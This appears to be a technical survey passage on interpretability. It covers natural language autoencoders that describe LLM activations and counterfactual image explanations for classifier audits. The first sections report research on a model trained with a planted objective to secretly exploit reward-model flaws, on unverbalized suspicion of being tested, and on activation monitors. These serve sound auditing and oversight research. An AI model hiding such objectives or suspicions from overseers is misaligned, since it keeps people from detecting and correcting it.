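Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, train a verbalizer without questions and answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, pair it with a second model, the reconstructor. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens, and the reconstructor tries to recover $h$ from $z$ alone. The verbalizer's reward is essentially

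$$-\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2,$$

where $\hat{h}(z)$ is the reconstruction. Both models start as copies of the target and first practise on summaries written by another Claude model. Without this practice, the descriptions sometimes turned into garbled text that the reconstructor could nevertheless use. The reward therefore doesn't keep the descriptions readable by itself. That depends on the verbalizer's prior and the summaries.

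The prior also fills in details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than names and quotations, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to check individual claims this way.

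*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

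However, a second language model that read only the descriptions could answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy. Lek and colleagues also swapped each description for that of a very similar text with a different answer, much like testing a brain decoder on a mismatched scan. In autoencoders they trained themselves, the right description initially made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the swapped description did, and this rose to between three and eleven times early in training. The descriptions therefore contain information about the particular text, despite their many false details.

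The share of unsupported claims also rose as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that it stayed roughly flat in the Claude models. The reward may explain the rise, because it does not require names to be correct, and a wrong name of the right kind may still help the reconstructor get closer to the activation.

However, a claim that the text doesn't support can still be true of the target. If the target infers a writer's nationality that the text never states, a correct report of that inference counts as unsupported. This measure penalizes privileged information along with invented names, so we can't use it to determine how often the descriptions are wrong about the target.

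### Suspicions that a model doesn't express

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested when it doesn't say so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

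The verbalizer could have produced some of these mentions itself. It is a version of Claude, so it may be able to recognize tests. For example, some descriptions named the coding benchmark SWE-bench. If the activations conveyed only the format of the task, the verbalizer could have recognized the benchmark from that format even if the target hadn't. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the number of flags or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations tested, but it also removed the cues a verbalizer could use to identify a test.

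A more direct experiment changed the activations and kept the prompts the same. The researchers added a vector that represents being tested, and the flags became more frequent on all six evaluations they tried. Subtracting the vector made the flags less frequent. So the descriptions respond to this information in the activations, although the experiment doesn't show how many of the original flags came from it.

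They also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn each edit into a change in the target's activations. When they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description of a half-finished poem, along with related words, the target changed its rhyme about half the time. This shows that the reconstructor can translate words into activations that affect the target. It is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, because the word "mouse" might push the target towards mice even if the original description was wrong.

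Their most practical test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted objective. It was trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and had learned to exploit those flaws in secret. Auditing agents that could use the autoencoder found this root cause without access to the training data, sometimes because the autoencoder's descriptions named the study.

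But the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under audit, so it had learned about the study too. In the same situation, Li and colleagues' verbalizers reported facts that the target didn't know. This hardly matters to the auditor, since the planted knowledge is real whichever copy it comes from. But the result is much weaker evidence that the activations contained the knowledge.

A difference between two layers suggests that the activations did influence the descriptions. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models in general, while those from one trained just before the midpoint did. Both verbalizers presumably started with the same knowledge, so it can't explain the difference alone, though differences in training might. A stronger check would be to give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku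 3.5 and see whether its descriptions still mention the study.

### Use in audits and monitoring

Anthropic used its autoencoders in the pre-deployment audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The company also wants monitors that inspect activations directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy them, because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and a monitor that reads only the written reasoning may therefore miss more. Autoencoders could do only part of this monitoring, because each description runs to about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to describe every token that a model processes during a full-scale training run.

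A description can still be a useful lead if researchers can check it another way. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one such case, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. They searched the training data and found such examples.

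## Which tests separate the classifier's contribution from the generator's?

A generator can add features that the classifier ignores, leave out features that it uses, or draw the target class without relying on the classifier at all. No single test detects all of these faults. The two easiest tests are to run the explanation method without the classifier and to run it with an untrained one. Both can give reassuring results even when the explanation is wrong.

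### Two controls that can both come out clean

Running the generator without the classifier's guidance, and with everything else unchanged, gives a generator-only baseline. This shows what detail the generator loses on its own, whether it alters objects such as pendants, and, if the prompt names the target class, how often the name alone produces that class.

Randomizing the classifier's weights removes everything the classifier has learned but keeps the guidance. Any class information that still appears in the output must therefore come from another source. Väth and colleagues, for example, traced recognizable edits to the second classifier in the method.

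Neither control detects entanglement, because a generator consistently adds correlated features only when guidance consistently pushes the image towards a particular feature. In the linear model with grey hair and wrinkles, the edit is $c\,\Sigma w / (w^T \Sigma w)$, where $c$ is the required increase in the score. Without guidance, $c$ is zero and nothing changes. With random weights, $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely, and reversing $w$ reverses the edit, so the change in wrinkles averages to zero over many random networks. A classifier that has learned to recognize grey hair always pushes towards grey hair, so the generator always adds wrinkles.

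The table compares these cases, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two features as before. Each classifier's score has a variance of 1 and each edit raises it by 2, so that the classifiers are comparable.

| What guides the edit | Wrinkles added by the edit | Rise in the score when only wrinkles increase by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – |
| Random weights (average) | 0 | 0 |
| A classifier that uses only hair | 1.6 | 0 |
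| A classifier that weights hair and wrinkles equally | 1.9 | 0.53 |

Both controls give zero for the classifier that uses only hair, so we might credit it with all 1.6 units of wrinkling, even though it ignores wrinkles. For the classifier that does use wrinkles, the useful comparison is with the hair-only classifier, and the two differ by only 0.3 units. The last column separates them much more clearly.

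### An invented audit

In this invented example, an auditor wants to know whether an age classifier relies on glasses. The auditor takes 200 photographs of people without glasses, edits each one towards "older", and counts how many of the edited faces wear glasses. The auditor then repeats the procedure with three controls.

| What guides the edit | Edited faces with glasses |
|---|---|
| The age classifier | 40% |
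| Nothing | 3% |
| The same network with random weights | 4% |
| A classifier trained so that it cannot use glasses | 37% |

A classifier that doesn't use glasses could also produce the results in the first three rows, even though the generator rarely adds glasses by itself and an untrained network doesn't make it do so. A generator trained on ordinary photographs has probably learned that glasses are more common on older faces. Any classifier that pushes a face towards old age, for whatever reason, will then tend to make the generator add glasses.

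The last row tests this explanation. To obtain a classifier that ignores glasses, the auditor could train it on each face with and without glasses and penalize any difference between the two outputs. The auditor would then have to check that adding glasses to new faces doesn't change the output.

The gap between 40% and 37% is 3 percentage points. If we treat the two sets of edits as independent samples, its standard error is

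$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{200} + \frac{0.37 \times 0.63}{200}} \approx 0.049.$$

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 9.5 points, so the interval runs from −6.5 to 12.5 points. The audit therefore provides no good evidence that the classifier's edits contain more glasses when it relies on glasses to classify. A moderate effect is still possible, but even at the top of the interval, more than two thirds of the glasses would have appeared anyway.

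Reducing the margin of error to 3 points would take about 2,000 edits per classifier. Using the same photographs and random noise in both runs, and comparing the results face by face, needs fewer edits. Suppose that, of 200 faces, 70 gain glasses in both runs, 10 only with the age classifier and 4 only with the control. The gap is still 3 points, but the margin falls to about 3.6.

Finally, the auditor adds glasses to the original photographs and changes nothing else. The classifier's score, which runs from 0 to 1, moves by 0.01. Together with the small gap, this suggests that the classifier hardly relies on glasses and that the generator adds them because they correlate with age. The auditor should not report glasses as one of the classifier's criteria.

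A change of 0.01 can still reflect a real effect if the scores start close to 0 or 1. Doubling the odds of "older" raises a score of 0.50 to 0.67, but raises a score of 0.01 only to about 0.02. The auditor should therefore use faces near the decision boundary, or measure the score before the network converts it into a probability. The auditor should also check individual faces, since large rises and large falls could average to nearly zero.

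The control classifier also has a weakness, because retraining produces a different network. Without glasses to rely on, it may rely more on grey hair. If grey hair often appears with glasses in the generator's training data, the edits made for the control may contain glasses more often. The 37% could therefore be higher than it would be for the original classifier if that classifier ignored glasses. Adding only glasses to an image avoids this problem because it tests the original classifier directly.

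### Planted shortcuts

The opposite control uses a classifier known to rely on a certain feature. Researchers link an irrelevant feature to the label in the training data, confirm that the classifier has learned the shortcut, and check whether the explanation shows it. The altered classes of 2016 also tested for omissions, in feature visualization.

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* compared four methods this way. In one synthetic dataset, the brightness of a small square determined the correct label, but the background covered far more pixels and its brightness was correlated with the square's. A classifier trained on these images learned to use the background. The paper measured how often each method's successful edits changed the background, as a percentage of how often the background was the dominant feature.

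| Method | Labels flipped | Background changed, relative to its true role |
|---|---|---|
| SCE (the paper's own method) | 100% | 103.9% |
| ACE | 3.4% | 36.7% |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | 7.4% |
| DiME | 31.9% | 0% |

An auditor who relied on DiME's edits would have concluded that the classifier didn't use the background. The generator probably didn't cause this error, because all four methods used the same type of diffusion model. Among other differences, SCE follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier. Without the smoothing, it flipped only 2% of the labels. The paper suggests that the other methods get stuck where the classifier's output is flat or has a local minimum. So a feature can be missing from an explanation because the search failed, even if the generator could have produced it.

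The paper also improves on the usual agreement score by training the second network to imitate the target classifier instead of predicting the true labels. This copy should inherit the shortcut, so an edit that reveals the shortcut also flips the copy's prediction, while noise that exploits the original network's particular weights usually does not. In a second experiment, a mark resembling a copyright tag appeared mostly on faces with one of the two smile labels. DiME flipped 88.5% of the target classifier's predictions, but only 12.4% of those edits also flipped the copy's prediction. For SCE, the figures were 94.0% and 100%.

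Testing whether an edit also flips a copy of the classifier does not reveal which features the generator added. If an edit contains grey hair and unnecessary wrinkles, the hair flips the predictions of both the original and the copy, so the test misses the wrinkles. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, which has some of the same authors, treats these agreement scores as necessary but not sufficient. It gives more weight to whether the edits help repair the classifier.

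To measure this, a simulated user who knows the correct labels inspects the edits that flipped the classifier. If an edit hasn't changed the true class, the edited image is added to the training data with its original label. Gain is the share of the classifier's errors on shortcut-free data that retraining removes. With the squares, retraining on SCE's edits removed 93.4% of these errors, compared with 9.3% for DiME's.

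The edits that go back into training are called "false" counterfactuals. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses the same distinction and notes that an edit to a non-causal feature might indicate a learned shortcut. Such an edit can accurately describe a faulty classifier, but it could also show a feature that the generator changed alongside the one that mattered. Gain doesn't distinguish these cases either, because a generator that changed backgrounds at random would also produce images that flip a background-dependent classifier, and training on them would weaken the link between background and label.

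Planted shortcuts can also mislead if the generator learns from the same images as the classifier. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) tied hair colour to gender in 98% of the training faces, which is a correlation of 0.96 if each attribute splits the faces evenly. In the linear model, a generator that has learned this correlation adds 1.92 units of the gender feature for every 2 units of hair colour, even if the classifier uses only hair colour. The planted feature would then appear in the edits whether or not the classifier used it.

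An experiment with planted shortcuts needs a second classifier, trained on data without the shortcut and explained with the same generator. If the planted feature appears in explanations of the first classifier but not the second, the method has passed tests for both omissions and additions. A 98% link between the shortcut and the label makes the test easy, because a classifier that relies on a weaker shortcut may need only a small change to that feature.

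### Changing one attribute alone

Some generators accept a named attribute as an input, so a researcher can change that attribute without using the classifier. The researcher then runs the classifier only on the finished image.

Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, used such a generator to look for a planted shortcut in classifiers that detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The shortcut was the X-ray's view. Chest X-rays have two standard views, depending on whether the beam enters from the front or the back. They built ten training sets with a steadily stronger link between view and effusion, and trained classifiers on each. They then used the generator to change the view of every test image and counted how often the effusion prediction changed.

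The rate rose from 11% with no planted preference for either view to 47% with the strongest preference. The control used flips, small shifts and colour changes, which left the view alone and required no generator. Their effect stayed flat across the ten levels, so general sensitivity to altered images does not explain the rise. Ordinary testing would have missed the shortcut, because the classifiers' AUC (a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5) stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 when the test images had the same bias as the training images.

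The 11% is harder to interpret than the rise. When Xing and colleagues checked the edited images with a separate network, effusion status matched the original in only 72.6% of them. Either the generator changed the fluid along with the view or the network misjudged some images. If the generator changed the fluid, even a classifier that ignored the view would change some of its predictions. The trend across ten levels is better evidence than any single rate, because the same generator made all the edits.

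They also measured how much the choice of judge matters by running six public classifiers on the same images, which their generator had edited to add or remove an effusion. The share of edits counted as successful ranged from 32.0% to 47.2% depending on the classifier, although all six ranked the competing methods in nearly the same order. In the invented audit, the auditor should likewise use one glasses detector for every run and trust the differences between runs more than the percentages.

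Sometimes investigators can physically change the attribute. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes how investigators found that an approved skin-cancer system relied partly on the violet ink surgeons use to mark skin. They compared the system's output before and after someone applied the ink to a patient's skin. With the same lesion in both images and no generator involved, this test is about as direct as possible, but few attributes are as easy to add as ink.

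*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals* tries to automate the test. The method represents an image as a combination of many learned components, changes one of them and decodes the result into a new image. The change counts as a "verified flip" only if the real classifier changes its label and encoding the new image again shows that the component moved in the intended direction.

For a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, the method ranked a component named "tracks" highly, with 40 verified flips. The image pairs showed that the component represented a central view down a receding track, not rails in general as the name suggested. Retraining against this component raised accuracy, averaged over groups defined by class and tracks, from 96.4% to 97.2%, which modestly supports the finding.

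However, the verification checks only that the chosen component changed, not that the others stayed the same. If the decoder changes the train's body whenever it changes the view, the flip still counts as verified for "tracks".

### Confining the edit to a region

Another approach is to limit which part of the image the generator can change. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) begins with a photograph of a jay that an earlier method had edited until the classifier labelled it a bulbul, another bird. The edit changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell from the edit which changes had altered the label.

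Their method requires every pixel outside a chosen region to stay as it was. Writing $x^*$ for the original image and $R$ for a mask that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, it samples from

$$p\big(x \mid \arg\max_{y'} f(y' \mid x) = y,\; (1-R) \odot x = (1-R) \odot x^*\big),$$

where $y$ is the target class and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. In practice, an inpainting model redraws the region while the classifier's gradient steers it towards the target class. The user can draw the region by hand. Alternatively, the method computes how much each pixel contributes to the current label, adds up these values over small squares and keeps the highest-scoring squares.

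For the jay, Sobieski and colleagues made one edit confined to the head and another confined to the body. They argue that this lets one "state with certainty" whether the new prediction is based on the head or the body. This is right as far as location goes, because if only the head's pixels changed, those changes caused the new label, and a redrawn branch can't have contributed.

But, as with MaskDiME, the generator decides what to draw inside the region. If it changes the beak, crest and head colour together, the constraint doesn't show which change the classifier needed. In the invented audit, a region around the eyes would contain the glasses, wrinkles, eyelids and eyebrows. Confining the edit there would remove grey hair from the explanation but leave the main question unanswered.

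A successful edit also doesn't show that the classifier normally relies on the region. On three pairs of similar ImageNet classes, the method flipped between 94.7% and 100% of labels with automatically chosen regions covering 10% to 30% of the image. Classifiers are so sensitive to small changes that many other regions might work too. A useful control would run the method on seemingly irrelevant regions of the same size, such as the sky behind the bird. If those edits succeed just as often, the flip rate is little evidence that the classifier relies on the head.

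The constraint also improves realism scores almost automatically, because most of each image is copied from the original. For zebras and sorrel horses, FID was 13.0 when the region covered 30% of the image, 9.5 at 20% and 8.0 at 10%, although the guidance was also stronger at 10%. DVCE, which has no such constraint, scored 33.1.

### Changing the generator

One test is to replace the generator and keep the classifier. If the explanation changes, the difference comes from the generator. This test is good at finding one generator's peculiarities. In the linear model, it would reveal the extra wrinkling that a generator adds when it exaggerates the correlation between wrinkles and grey hair.

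Agreement between generators is much weaker evidence. Two generators trained on the same photographs will probably both learn that glasses and wrinkles go with age, so both will add them. To test for this, the auditor has to remove the correlation from the training data, for example by training a new generator on faces where glasses are equally common at every age. If the glasses then largely disappear from the edits, they came from the correlation in the original training data and not from the classifier.

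Changing the generator's sampling settings takes less work. Roos and colleagues found that these settings can strengthen or weaken the links between attributes. If the share of edits with glasses varies with the settings while the classifier stays the same, that share can't be a fixed property of the classifier. But a constant share wouldn't rule out the generator's influence, because the generator could link the attributes at every setting.

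A second generator is particularly important when the first has been used to repair the classifier. Xing and colleagues added X-rays with altered views to the training data to weaken the shortcut, then tested the repaired classifier with a different generator. They explain that a classifier might otherwise seem robust only because it had adapted to the first generator's edits. With the strongest planted link, changing the view altered 11.5% of the repaired classifier's predictions, compared with 59.3% without the repair. The two generators were probably adapted from the same pretrained model, so they may share some tendencies.

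### Confirmation on real photographs

Researchers can also use a generated image to form a hypothesis about the classifier, then test that hypothesis on real photographs. The image's faults matter less here, because the evidence comes from how the classifier responds to the photographs.

Augustin and colleagues used DiG-IN to find errors in a classifier based on CLIP, which classifies a photograph by comparing it with the text of each class name. They searched for images where CLIP had high confidence in a class and ConvNeXt, a network trained on ImageNet, had low confidence in it. The generator is the same for both networks, so the disagreement has to come from the classifiers.

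The search produced plain waffles for "waffle iron", stone bridges for "steel arch bridge", and spoons on a wooden table for "wooden spoon". For "space bar", the keyboard key, it produced the words "space bar" in front of a starry background. In each case, CLIP seemed to respond to parts of the class name instead of the named object.

Augustin and colleagues then searched LAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images, with phrases such as "an image of a spoon on a wooden table". CLIP made the same errors on the real images they found. Stable Diffusion can't explain these errors, since it didn't make the images. The examples don't show how common the errors are.

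This kind of confirmation works well for a claim about a whole category, such as "CLIP calls stone bridges steel", but less well for a claim about one feature among several that occur together. For example, an age classifier will give real people with glasses higher scores than people without them even if it ignores glasses, because people who wear glasses are older on average. To test whether the glasses themselves raise the score, the auditor needs photographs of the same people with and without glasses, or at least of people of the same apparent age.

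The most thorough audit of this kind is *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues. It examined five classifiers meant to distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes in skin images, including two publicly available smartphone apps. The journal version is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

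For every photograph, a generator made one version that the system considered benign and one that it considered malignant. Two dermatologists compared these versions with each other, without knowing which was which, and listed the differences. Comparing two edits removes some of the generator's habits. Suppose the generator makes the same change $h$ to every picture, and the push towards "malignant" or "benign" adds or subtracts $\delta$. The difference between the versions is

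$$(x + h + \delta) - (x + h - \delta) = 2\delta,$$

so $h$ cancels. Entangled features don't cancel, because they are part of $\delta$.

DeGrave and colleagues reduced entanglement by changing how the generator trains. In the earlier version of their method, the discriminator compared an edited image with real images that received the target prediction. This rewarded the generator for copying everything typical of those images, including features that the classifier ignored. In the new version, the discriminator compares the edited image with real images of every kind, which removes that reward. They also retrained some generators from scratch and found that the same attributes differed between the benign and malignant versions. This rules out an accident of a single training run as the explanation, but not a correlation that every generator would learn from the same data.

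Across thousands of responses, the dermatologists noted darker pigment in the lesion more often than any other difference for every system, and dermatologists use this feature too. But the systems also responded to features of doubtful medical value, such as hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and a pink tint over the whole image. For one system, the dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness in up to 42% of the pairs.

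DeGrave and colleagues confirmed the finding about pinkness without a generator. They used a formula to shift the colours of 20,260 real skin images and recorded how each system's output changed. One system, DeepDerm, rated pinker images as more benign, and another, Scanoma, rated them as more malignant, as in the generated pairs. The largest change in output was 0.17. This method combines two of the strongest tests because it changes only one attribute and uses real photographs.

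They could not do the same for most of the other attributes, so the evidence for those still depends on the generator. For example, no reliable technique can add an irregular pattern of pigment to a lesion without changing anything else. The selection of images may also matter, because the study kept only photographs for which all five systems produced usable pairs, about 100 from each of two collections, to compare the systems fairly.

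In one of the more worrying findings, the malignant versions often had darker skin around the lesion, especially for a system trained only on light skin. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their generators may entangle skin tone with lighting, so the images can't show which of the two the systems respond to. Either would be a concern, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately. Photographs of the same patients under different lighting would show how much of the effect lighting alone can produce.
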